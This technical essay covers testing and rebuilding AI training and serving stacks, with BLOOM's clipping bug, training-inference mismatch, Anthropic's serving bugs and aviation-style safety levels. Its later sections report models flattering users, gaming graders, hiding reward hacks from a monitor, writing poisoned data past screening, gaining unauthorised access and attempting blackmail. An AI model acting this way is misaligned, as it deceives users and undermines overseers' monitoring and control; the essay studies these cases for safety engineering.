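*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examines 88 silent faults. Users' own code and training frameworks each accounted for 32% of them, mathematical operations and hardware for 12% each, and compilers for 8%. The rest had other causes.

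One example comes from 2022, when Hugging Face was training BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights, on 384 GPUs. The parallelism layer split the large matrices among GPUs but gave each GPU a full copy of some small normalization weights, and those copies had to stay identical. The optimizer was supposed to clip gradients (shrink any that were too large), but for the copied weights it clipped them only on the first GPU. The copies drifted apart while the loss and accuracy looked normal. Developers noticed after 10 days and needed 9 more days to merge the copies and limit the damage.

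An optimizer test on one GPU would have passed this code, because the first GPU clipped its gradients correctly. A test comparing gradients across GPUs could also have passed if it compared them only before clipping. The damage becomes visible when someone merges the copies into one checkpoint. When the researchers reproduced the bug in a small model, merging changed the loss on test text by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and by 4.7% after 4,000.

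TrainCheck is a tool that infers rules from working training programs and checks whether new runs obey them. For example, weights shared by several GPUs must be identical. Its developers reproduced 20 real silent errors, and TrainCheck detected 18, each within one training step. Monitors that watched overall signals such as loss and accuracy detected two, both in models that had stopped learning entirely.

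*torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) runs 18 checks on a model and one batch of data, typically in about a second. It caught 78% of the faults that Gwardys inserted into 191 previously unseen models. But Gwardys also shows that 15 of the 18 real errors released by TrainCheck's developers could not be caught by any test of the model alone.

Some of these 15 faults could have been found without testing the whole stack. Two were in data pipelines, where a separate test could have caught them, and three came from data lost in transfers between GPUs. Others were in the code that connects the layers. One training loop never cleared the old gradients before calculating new ones, and one user called the model in a way that bypassed the code keeping the GPUs' weights in step. So 15 out of 18 is strong evidence against testing only the model code, but weaker evidence against single-layer tests in general.

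### A stack that AI agents wrote

*VibeTensor* (Xu, Chen et al., 2026) describes an NVIDIA experiment in which AI agents rebuilt a large part of what PyTorch does. People set the goals and priorities but didn't review individual changes or run the tests. The agents wrote each change, compiled it, ran tests, compared selected operations with PyTorch, and kept the change if it passed. After about two months, the system could train small models on NVIDIA GPUs.

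| Component | Files | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Core runtime, in C++ and CUDA | 218 | 63,543 |
| Kernel collection | 203 | 55,882 |
| C++ tests | 194 | 32,042 |
| Python tests | 225 | 21,913 |
| Plugins | 50 | 17,500 |
| Python interface | 33 | 9,016 |
| JavaScript interface | 17 | 2,010 |
| Total | 940 | 201,906 |

Tests make up more than a quarter of the code, and they caught many ordinary mistakes. In one attention kernel, for example, the agents had mixed up natural and base-2 logarithms, and comparing the kernel's output with PyTorch's revealed the error.

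Another fault ruined training only after many steps. The program summed gradients in GPU memory that it had reserved but not cleared. Adding a gradient of 0.2 gives the right total if the memory happens to contain zeros, but gives 5.2 if it still contains 5 from an earlier calculation. A test that runs the calculation once on fresh memory can easily pass, whereas a training loop keeps reusing the same memory. The agents fixed the fault by clearing the memory first, and they added tests that train for several steps.

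The parts also combined into a slow system, which Xu and colleagues call a "Frankenstein" effect. The agents gave the whole program a single lock that lets only one gradient calculation run at a time. This is a reasonable way to prevent some calculations from blocking each other forever, but it can also make independent work wait, which leaves fast kernels underused.

Some of VibeTensor's kernels were faster than PyTorch's when timed separately. With settings similar to nanochat's, one attention kernel ran the forward pass 1.54 times as fast as PyTorch's. But VibeTensor took 1.7 to 6.2 times as long as PyTorch to train three small models. On an H100 GPU, a training step for a small language model on Shakespeare's text took 81 milliseconds in VibeTensor and 14 in PyTorch. Four newer GPUs together processed only 1.7 times as much data per second as one.

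Xu and colleagues didn't measure how much of the slowdown came from the lock. They also timed most of the kernels inside PyTorch, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. People might not make the same design choices as AI agents, but a human team given only correctness tests could easily make the same kind of mistake. Testers should therefore set a speed target for the joined system before the team starts designing its parts.

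### When two engines disagree about the same token

Reinforcement learning connects two layers that can otherwise work separately, because the training code trains the model on answers generated by the inference engine. To calculate the gradients, the training code computes the probability of every token in those answers with its own kernels. Even when both programs load identical weights, their probabilities differ slightly, which researchers call training-inference mismatch.

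*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from the model Qwen3-8B. After "The problem states", the inference engine chose the word "that", while the training code gave a probability of about 56% to a colon followed by a line break.

A simplified case shows why this matters. Suppose only tokens A and B are possible. The training code gives each a probability of 0.5, but the inference engine picks A 60% of the time. Both lead to equally good answers with a score of 1, so training should favour neither. Each time the engine picks A, the update pushes the model towards A by 0.5, and each time it picks B, the update pushes the model away from A by 0.5. If the engine used the training code's probabilities, the average push would be:

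0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0

With the engine's actual choices, it is:

0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1

The model therefore moves towards A for no good reason. The standard remedy, importance sampling, multiplies each push by p/q, where p is the training code's probability for the token and q is the engine's. Multiplying by 0.5/0.6 for A and 0.5/0.4 for B brings the average push back to zero.

#### How much damage it does

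The paper with the Qwen3-8B example tests whether mismatch alone can ruin training. It introduces VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities match the training code's bit for bit. VeXact shares the training code's model implementation and uses batch-invariant kernels. The paper compares training the same models with VeXact and with the ordinary engine vLLM.

A mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights reached a score of 0.534 on a 2024 mathematics competition with VeXact. With vLLM, its score rose to 0.293, then started to fall after step 280 and dropped to 0.067. In a smaller model trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, VeXact kept the training reward around 0.93. With vLLM and the usual way of recalculating probabilities, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 in the first 650 steps and was close to zero after step 1,665. Standard measures of how far the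 model had moved from its previous version stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps, so they gave no early warning.

These experiments used only mathematics problems, but changing the engine alone changed the outcome, which is good evidence that the mismatch caused the collapse.

#### Rival remedies

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the mismatch to bfloat16 and recommends FP16, an older 16-bit format that keeps 11 significant bits instead of 8. The next number after 1 is about 1.001 in FP16 and 1.008 in bfloat16, so two programs are more likely to round to the same result in FP16. In the paper's experiments, switching to FP16 made training more stable across several methods and models.

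FP16 covers a much smaller range of numbers than bfloat16, which BLOOM's developers adopted because their loss kept exploding in FP16. Qi and colleagues argue that range matters less in reinforcement learning because earlier training has already settled the typical size of the model's numbers. Programs can also keep small gradients from rounding to zero by multiplying the loss by a large factor before calculating the gradients, then dividing the gradients by the same factor.

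Qi and colleagues also object that importance sampling leaves a deployment gap. Although it corrects the gradients, training still optimises the model for the probabilities computed by the training code, and users get answers from the inference engine, whose probabilities can differ. They estimate that the extra calculation takes up about 25% of training.

Mixture-of-experts models are affected most, because a tiny rounding difference can make the two programs send a token to different experts. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that the differences in an ordinary model were consistent with bfloat16 rounding, but a mixture-of-experts model had many more extreme ones. Exact importance sampling then becomes unstable, because a few tokens get huge multipliers.

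Many training programs limit the multiplier to a fixed cap, such as 2. Yu, Zhao and colleagues instead use a cap that depends on p:

cap = 1 + λ × (1 − p)

If λ is 2, the cap is 2.8 for a token with p = 0.1 and 1.2 for one with p = 0.9. The cap is higher for improbable tokens because the same underlying disagreement between the programs changes their multipliers much more. A fixed cap therefore acts mostly on improbable tokens. For each of the three models tried, the new cap gave the best average score on five mathematics tests. Another remedy records which experts the inference engine chose and makes the training code use the same ones.

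In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) point out that old weights also cause mismatch. Some systems save time by letting the engine keep generating answers with old weights while training continues. The researchers trained a model with 0.6 billion weights for 40 steps on arithmetic puzzles, once with an engine that used 8-bit numbers and once with an engine that kept its initial weights throughout.

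| Remedy | Accuracy with 8-bit engine | Accuracy with old weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| PPO clipping | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| Importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Importance sampling and centering | 46.0% | 32.0% |

The model started at 8.2% and reached 46.5% when trained without either problem. PPO clipping limits how much an update can gain from changing a token's probability. Score centering subtracts the average push at each position, which was 0.1 in the example with A and B. Score centering worked best with the 8-bit engine but much worse with old weights, where the error grows as training continues. PPO's result of zero may partly reflect how the researchers set it up, since it worked with old weights in an earlier study. The runs were also short and the model was small, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

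In a rebuild test, an engine and a training program can therefore each match its reference within tolerance but still differ enough from each other to ruin reinforcement learning. Testers should give both the same weights and tokens and compare their probabilities directly. They should check the largest differences as well as the average, because VeXact's developers saw small average differences alongside extreme ones. A short reinforcement learning run should follow, but ten steps would not be enough, since the collapse in the 30-billion-weight model began after step 280.

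### Anthropic's three serving bugs

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises Anthropic's explanation that three separate faults had overlapped. The company served Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and the faults affected different models and platforms at different times.

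The first fault, from 5 August, sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for very long texts. At first it affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests among servers, then raised that share to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

The second, which began on 25 August, was a wrong setting on TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters.

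The third involved the compiler for Google's TPUs. Claude's probabilities were in bfloat16, but the compiler did some operations in 32-bit arithmetic. Two steps that should have picked the same token as the most probable could therefore pick different ones, and the engine sometimes dropped the most probable token. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code that selects tokens and removed the workaround, because they believed they had fixed the cause.

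This exposed another fault in the compiler. The engine used a fast approximate operation to find the most probable tokens, and the operation returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after this one, and even on whether debugging tools were on. The same code gave correct results on a CPU. Anthropic switched to an exact operation and did more of the arithmetic in 32 bits, which made the engine slightly less efficient.

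A test that supplied fixed probabilities to the token-selection step alone could easily have missed this fault, because the surrounding operations affected the result. To catch it, the test would have had to run inside the compiled engine, on TPUs and with many batch sizes.

Anthropic checked new versions with benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers try them by hand, and released them to a small group of users first. But Claude often recovers from a single bad token, so the benchmark scores didn't reflect what users noticed. The mix of symptoms across platforms was confusing, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that as late as 12 September, the company was finding that one of the faults also affected Claude Opus 3.

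In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced new complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products. The inference layer was unaffected, so even a perfect test of that layer would have missed all three.

### A thin end-to-end rebuild

Single-layer tests are still worth running first, because they find many faults cheaply and show where each one is. A laboratory should then add one thin end-to-end rebuild, in which the team writes a simple version of every layer, joins them, and trains and serves a small model. nanochat's 8,304 lines and four-hour training run give an idea of the scale. But a plain run on one machine would miss many of the faults described here, so the exercise should deliberately include the features that cause trouble:

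1. Train for several thousand steps on at least four GPUs, with some weights split among them and others copied. Use gradient accumulation.
2. Stop partway, merge the pieces into one checkpoint, and resume on a different number of GPUs.
3. Load the weights into the rebuilt inference engine and compare its token probabilities with the training code's.
4. Run several hundred steps of reinforcement learning on answers from that engine. If the laboratory's main models use experts, the small one should too.
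5. Serve the finished model to many users' requests at once, and send the evaluation harness's questions by the same route.

During training, testers can apply rules like TrainCheck's, which require copied weights to stay identical on every GPU and each optimizer step to change the weights that the model actually uses. One newly discovered bug broke the second rule because the user had created the optimizer before the parallelism code replaced the model's weights. The optimizer still held the old weights, so the model stopped learning.

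The joined system should pass only if its loss and reward stay within the range seen in repeated runs of the old stack and it meets the speed target. Testers could also put BLOOM's clipping fault into a copy of the code to confirm that their checks detect it.

If the joined system fails, testers can replace the rebuilt layers with the old ones, one at a time, as long as the old and rebuilt layers use the same interfaces. If the problem disappears only when they replace the optimizer, the optimizer is probably at fault. If replacing either the optimizer or the parallelism code fixes it, the two rebuilt layers probably make different assumptions about each other.

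A small rebuild will still miss faults that appear only at the largest scale. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that faults become more frequent as models and clusters grow, and that many give no clear signal. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) describes defective GPUs at ByteDance that corrupted results only with particular training data. Engineers diagnosed them by replaying the exact workload that had failed instead of running generic tests.

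A rebuild on one machine with NVIDIA GPUs will miss faults that depend on a laboratory's particular mix of servers. It would have missed Anthropic's routing error, which required two kinds of server, and its compiler fault, which required TPUs. A laboratory that serves its models on several kinds of chip should repeat at least the serving step on each.

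## Which parts are safety-critical?

A part of the stack is safety-critical if its failure could cause or hide serious harm. The amount of code in a part is a poor guide to this. The reward weights in reinforcement learning may take up one line, while thousands of lines of kernel code may affect only training speed. It is easier to start from the functions that keep a model safe and then work out which layers each function needs.

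| Function | Parts that do the work | Layers they depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping what the model learns to pursue | Data filters, example conversations, reinforcement learning environments, graders | Data pipeline, optimizer, inference engine |
| Measuring whether the model is safe | Safety tests, scoring rules, test environments | Evaluation harness, inference engine |
| Limiting the model in use | Safety classifiers, monitoring, access controls | Tokenizer, inference engine |
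| Stopping the model or returning to an earlier version | Off switch, release controls, stored weights | Checkpoint system, tokenizer, inference engine |

Most of the parts in the middle column are outside the nine layers, so a team could rebuild every layer of nanochat without showing that it could rebuild a grader, a safety classifier or a monitoring system. The inference engine is in every row because it generates the answers that graders and safety tests score, serves the model that the classifiers protect, and has to run the older version after a rollback. The tokenizer is listed because special tokens can be faked and because old weights only work with the vocabulary they were trained on.

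Test environments can also cause harm directly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems because a misconfigured test environment was connected to the open internet.

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, involved all four functions within a week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

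OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning with several weighted reward signals. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how this can happen even when no signal is faulty. Suppose an honest answer gets 0.8 from the main signal and 0.4 from users' ratings, while a flattering answer gets 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer scores 0.72 and the flattering one 0.58. If the two signals count equally, the scores are 0.60 and 0.70, so training now favours flattery.

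OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the update's sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company trusted the good test results and launched.

The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI saw that the model was misbehaving, and late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

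OpenAI published this explanation within days and didn't report an experiment that isolated the cause, so the role of the ratings is a plausible guess. It is clearer that the evaluations lacked a test for flattery. A rebuilt evaluation harness that perfectly matched the old one would have lacked that test too and approved the same update. A rebuilt reward system with the same weights would also have reproduced the flattery. People who rebuild these parts should therefore have to explain which behaviour each test is meant to catch and which behaviour each weight is meant to encourage.

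### Models that learn to please the grader

A grader's mistakes are more serious if the model learns to seek the grader's approval. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this tendency, which they call reward-seeking, at OpenAI and Apollo Research. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they measure it by how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about what the grader rewards change.

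Ordinary tests can't measure this well. If the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader behaves exactly like one that follows the developers. Telling the model that the two disagree doesn't solve the problem either, since it may recognise a test and choose whatever it expects the testers to approve of. Højmark and colleagues therefore put the disagreement into training documents:

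1. They used a language model to write two collections of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of the model on each collection. The documents described only what the grader and the leadership preferred, so the model had no example of an AI system's behaviour to imitate.
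3. They gave both copies the same task and compared what they did.

Each collection needs two parties with opposite preferences. In early trials with only one party, models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing, so the researchers couldn't tell whom a model was trying to satisfy.

In one task, the model could finish its work only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty to a supervisor. The researchers ran this task on two checkpoints from the reinforcement learning run that produced OpenAI's o3, with about 300 attempts in each condition.

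| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on which behaviour it had learned the grader rewarded. Its tendency to side with the grader also increased on average across 14 coding evaluations, though the trend was stronger in some than in others. In a separate experiment with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points in the ordinary model and 86 in a version trained to cheat on tests.

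The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so the results don't show how the released model behaved. The documents may also have had side effects. At the early checkpoint, both collections made broken promises less common than before the extra training, probably because the documents made honesty more prominent. But the method did identify the right party when Højmark and colleagues tried it on three models they had trained to please a known party.

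Graders belong near the top of the list for a rebuild test, even though a grader may be a short program. A grader fault can spoil the evidence from a sound evaluation harness, because a model that has learned to satisfy graders may behave well whenever it recognises a safety test. Its high score is then weak evidence of what it would do elsewhere.

### Harmful data that passes screening

A data filter can also work as designed and still let harmful material through. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model try to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned but look harmless enough to pass a monitor like the ones in Anthropic's production training. Claude could practise against the monitor, and with enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

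The game was deliberately one-sided, and the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences. An outsider trying to poison a laboratory's data probably couldn't practise against its monitor, but a model working inside the laboratory might be able to, so access to the monitor is itself a safety question.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, gives figures for a related defence that monitors reinforcement learning for reward hacks. These are tricks that earn a high score without doing the task properly. Anthropic tested a key component of this monitoring on realistic examples, and it detected about 90% of the hacks often enough to treat them as a severe problem. Engineers then asked Mythos Preview to disguise the hacks that the monitor reliably caught. A single rewrite reduced detection rates by between 1% and 60%, but every hack stayed above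 the threshold for a severe problem. When the model could make up to 50 edits and see the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold.

Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models against this monitor. That is a reasonable defence of the monitor, but it depends on the training code keeping the monitor's verdicts out of the reward. If a rebuild team fed the verdicts into the reward by mistake, the test could become realistic.

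### Software levels and separation

Aviation engineers deal with such connections by giving each piece of software a level based on the worst effect its failure could have. They follow DO-178C, a standard that American and European regulators accept as a way to show that aircraft software is safe enough.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure |
|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft and many deaths |
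| B | Hazardous, such as serious or fatal injuries to a few people |
| C | Major, such as a significant loss of safety margin or some injuries |
| D | Minor, such as slightly more work for the crew |
| E | No effect on safety |

The level determines how much evidence the developer must produce. It depends on what the software does in a particular aircraft, so existing software may need more work before it can be used for a new purpose. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) tells developers to compare the level at which they built existing software with the level its new use requires, and to upgrade it if the old level is too low.

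AI evaluations can become more safety-critical in the same way. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI tested for problems such as deception mainly to track progress. Afterwards, it promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a release. Even if the code that runs a test stays the same, a fault in it could now affect whether a model is released.

A program can also need a higher level because of the software it's connected to. A program that shows films to passengers would normally be Level E. If it shares memory with the flight controls and could overwrite their data, it becomes Level A too, unless engineers separate the two so that a fault in one can't affect the other. The European regulator EASA's guidance, *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), lists a lack of such separation among the foreseeable causes of corrupted data.

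In an AI stack, both corrupted memory and information can cross a boundary. Laboratories read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, partly to look for signs that it intends to misbehave. The reward code shouldn't have access to this reasoning, because if a grader scores it, training may teach the model to write reasoning that looks good without changing how the model behaves.

Anthropic reports that a technical error exposed the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), to the reward code in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes were tasks on a graphical computer interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know whether it significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly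 accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises the company for taking a long time to notice the error.

The code responsible probably only passed text from one program to another. It might be Level D if judged by that job alone, but under the aviation rule it gets the level of the monitoring it could undermine. A laboratory that ranked parts by their apparent importance would have ranked it far too low.

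Anthropic also describes deliberately keeping monitoring, tests and training data separate. When engineers find a subtle problem through monitoring, they build a small, fixed test that recreates it and use the test to try out remedies. They make the training data for the remedy from a third source, and never train against the original monitoring. If monitoring later shows less of the problem, that is better evidence of a real improvement than if the model had been trained against the monitoring. People rebuilding a training pipeline would need to preserve these separations, and the output of a short test run would not reveal that they had removed one.

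### Listing the ways each layer could fail

Failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use for products from cars to medical devices, is useful alongside software levels. For each part, they write down how it could fail, what would happen next, and how anyone would notice. Asking what happens if the checkpoint system loads the wrong file produces an answer that people can check, while asking only how important the system is may produce a vague one.

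The table below combines the two methods for a hypothetical model that could help someone make a biological weapon if its safeguards failed.

| Layer | Possible failure | Worst effect | How people would notice | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | A filter keeps dangerous documents | The model learns dangerous methods | Tests of the model's knowledge | B |
| Evaluation harness | It records harmful answers as refusals | The laboratory releases the model without adequate safeguards | People read a sample of answers | A |
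| Checkpoint system | It can't restore the previous version | The laboratory has to choose between a harmful version and no service | An error message during the emergency | B |
| Kernels | They lower the safety classifier's scores | Dangerous requests get through | A comparison with another implementation | A, or C with separation |

These levels are judgements, and another laboratory could reasonably choose different ones. The data pipeline is at B because safety tests and classifiers still limit what users can get from the model. If the laboratory planned to publish the weights, outsiders could remove those protections, and the data filter would belong at A. The checkpoint system is at B because the laboratory could still switch the model off.

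Aviation rules would probably put the evaluation harness lower, because they are less strict about tools that only check software than about tools that help produce it, such as compilers. For Level A software, EASA's guidance assigns production tools to the strictest of five qualification levels and checking tools to the fourth or fifth. This makes sense for aircraft because a compiler can put an error into a correct program, whereas a faulty checking tool does harm only if the program also has an error for it to miss.

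Developers build a language model without a complete description of what it should do, so unwanted behaviour is normal during development, and tests are one of the main ways to find it. GPT-4o became sycophantic without a coding error, and the tests didn't cover the problem. That is a good reason to rate the test harness as safety-critical as the parts that shape the model, at least when developers use its scores to decide releases.

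The GPT-4o case also shows a weakness in this method. Analysing one part at a time could have covered the ratings signal, the memory feature and the fresher data without finding a failure in any of them. The laboratory therefore has to add rows for combinations of parts. Nobody can list every combination, so it could start with parts that change the same thing, such as all the signals that contribute to one reward.

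### Is every layer critical?

The kernels compute every answer, test result and classifier score, so a kernel fault could in principle alter any of them. The compiler fault that affected Claude in 2025 shows that faults this deep do reach users. One could conclude that every layer is safety-critical and that ranking them is a mistake.

However, a fault that can alter any output will not usually alter it in the most dangerous direction. Suppose a classifier blocks requests that score above 0.5, and a faulty kernel adds random errors of up to 0.05. The classifier's decision can change only for requests that should score between 0.45 and 0.55, and some of these will be harmless requests that it now blocks. If the error always lowers scores by 0.05, dangerous requests that should score between 0.50 and 0.55 get through, but those that should score 0.9 are still blocked. If the laboratory regularly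 sent the classifier requests that it should block, it would quickly notice a fault large enough to disable the classifier.

This argument is weaker if someone planted the fault deliberately. Anthropic lists hidden backdoors in code as one way a misaligned model could cause harm, although it judged the overall risk from Mythos Preview to be very low. A saboteur could make a kernel misbehave only on rare inputs, so that the arithmetic above wouldn't apply and a routine check would miss the fault. A laboratory can't dismiss this possibility, since distrust of AI-written code is one of the main reasons to run a rebuild test. Still, the numbers a kernel processes carry no label marking a request as dangerous, so it would probably be easier to hide a useful backdoor in the classifier's own code or in the access controls.

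Using separate safety checks is better than estimating what a saboteur would do. The laboratory could run a second classifier on different hardware with independently written kernels, and release an answer only if both classifiers approve. A single faulty kernel could then no longer let a dangerous request through. Comparing a sample of scores afterwards would take less computation, but would find the problem only after some answers had gone out. For Levels A and B, EASA similarly recommends considering protections that work while the software is running.

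So every layer may be critical in a stack where everything shares the same kernels and nothing checks them independently. The laboratory can make fewer layers critical by changing the stack, and should record which separations its ranking relies on. If someone later moves both classifiers onto the same kernels to save money, the kernels return to Level A.

### Do silent faults matter more than loud ones?

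Another approach ranks silent faults above obvious ones, because people can repair a crash as soon as they see it. The cases give this view considerable support. The problem with GPT-4o, whose evaluations looked good, didn't cause a crash, and neither did the error that exposed the reasoning of three models.

The total harm from a fault depends roughly on how bad it is and how long it lasts:

harm ≈ harm per day × (days to notice + days to repair)

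Silent faults take longer to notice. With GPT-4o, noticing the fault took about two days after the release was complete, and repairing it took roughly two more. A silent fault that wastes a few training tokens can last for years without becoming a safety problem, because it does almost no harm per day.

Some forms of failure mode and effects analysis can rank a minor failure above a catastrophic one because the minor one is harder to detect. They score severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores. A minor failure with scores of 2, 6 and 10 gets 120, while a catastrophic one with scores of 10, 2 and 1 gets 20. Difficulty of detection should count, but it shouldn't be able to outweigh severity like this.

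Faults that are easy to notice can also be dangerous, depending on when they happen and how the system responds. A checkpoint system that fails with a clear error message is an inconvenience during a routine test, but the same failure during an attempt to withdraw a harmful model could leave that model running for longer. If a classifier crashes, the serving software may refuse all requests until the classifier works again, or it may let them all through. The crash is equally easy to notice in both designs, but only the second lets dangerous answers reach users.

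A rebuild test measures only part of the formula. It shows whether people could carry out a repair, but little about how soon they would know one was needed. For some silent faults, the laboratory would gain more from a better check than from faster rebuilding. However, an independently rebuilt part can itself serve as a check on the original. If the rebuilt harness marks 40 answers as harmful and the old one marks 25 of them as refusals, the test has also found a silent fault. Rebuilding is therefore especially worthwhile for layers whose faults would have severe effects and that are hard to check by other means.

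### What if the model has to be retrained?

Kernels and parallelism could also rank near the top because a laboratory can't train a corrected model without them. Finding a fault in a grader would be of limited use if nobody could run the training to repair its effects.

Retraining isn't always the first remedy for a bad model update. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI reduced the damage with a new system prompt and removed the update by going back to an earlier model, and neither step required another training run. Both needed working release controls and an inference engine, and restoring the earlier model also needed usable old weights.

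But an earlier version helps only if it doesn't have the same fault. The error that exposed reasoning to the reward code affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 as well as Mythos Preview, so going back from Mythos Preview to either of them would not have avoided it. Anthropic needed to be able to train the model to respond to worrying behaviour it saw during an internal pilot of Mythos Preview. It added reinforcement learning environments that penalised the model for gaining extra access, for destructive ways of clearing up or getting around obstacles, and for going beyond its task.

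Training speed may matter less than it seems, because finding a remedy can take longer than applying it. Anthropic spent several months developing remedies for blackmail, which some Claude models had attempted in tests where they acted as agents. Suppose a remedy takes 13 weeks to develop and one week to train. If rebuilt kernels run at a fifth of the normal speed, training takes five weeks and the whole repair takes 18 weeks instead of 14. The delay is unwelcome, but the laboratory can keep the faulty model switched off until the repair is finished.

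Kernels and parallelism matter for recovery, but a slow, simple version would often be enough. Parallelism matters more. Slower, ordinary library operations can replace many specialised kernels, but a model too large for one GPU can't be trained in the usual way without working code to divide it.

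## Which parts are stable enough to skip?

A laboratory that can't test everything will want to leave out its stable parts. The only good reason to skip a part is that people still know how to write it, because a rebuild test exists to find out what people can still do. Engineers may also call a part stable because its code rarely changes, but that isn't a good reason to skip it.

Engineers can even lose know-how because code doesn't change. They stay in practice with a part they change every week, but not with one that has worked untouched for five years.

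The American nuclear weapons programme learned this from Fogbank, a classified material in the W76 warhead. The factory that made it in the 1980s had stopped production by the time the government needed more to refurbish the warheads. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in March 2009 that the agency in charge had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff with expertise had retired or left. Relearning how to make the material added $69 million to the cost of the refurbishment and delayed it by at least a year.

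Los Alamos National Laboratory later attributed part of the difficulty to a modern cleaning step that removed an impurity the material needed. The impurity had been present in one of the original ingredients, but the original workers hadn't known it mattered, so even complete records might not have mentioned it.

Software is easier to preserve because a copy of the code still runs. But code can also contain things like that impurity. In 2025, for example, Anthropic removed a workaround and exposed a compiler fault.

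### Measuring change and know-how

A laboratory could use five measures. A commit, in the first of them, is one saved set of changes to the code.

| Measure | What it indicates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | How often the code changes | A commit may correct a comment or replace an algorithm |
| Interface changes per year | How often neighbouring parts have to change too | It misses a new algorithm behind an old interface |
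| Independent implementations | Whether outsiders can build the part | An AI may have written them |
| Public teaching material | Whether a newcomer could learn it | It often covers only a simple version |
| Staff who changed it without AI in the past year | Whether the laboratory's own people can build it | Few laboratories are likely to record this |

The last measure is the most useful and the hardest to get, because a repository usually records who submitted a change, which may not be who wrote it. The laboratory would have to ask its staff or mark changes that people made unaided. Approving an AI's change shouldn't count, because an engineer can approve code without being able to write it.

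A part can also change when nobody edits it. Luu (2026), in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality*, describes vLLM tests that passed on a Monday and crashed that Wednesday, although none of the code changes in between looked related. The build had automatically picked up a new version of FlashInfer, a kernel library, which caused the crash. vLLM's developers now pin the version of every package they test with. A low commit count is weak evidence that a part is stable if its dependencies can still change.

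### Tokenizers and checkpoint formats

OpenAI's tokenizer library, tiktoken, changes slowly. ecosyste.ms' *openai/tiktoken committers* lists 51 commits between the project's start in December 2022 and about January 2025, 19 of them in the final year. A later ecosyste.ms record shows three in the 90 days before 11 August 2025. GitHub's *Update tiktoken requirement from &lt;0.12 to &lt;0.13* (2025) reprints the changes in version 0.12, which are mostly support for new Python versions, along with a minor speed improvement and recognition of the model name gpt-5.

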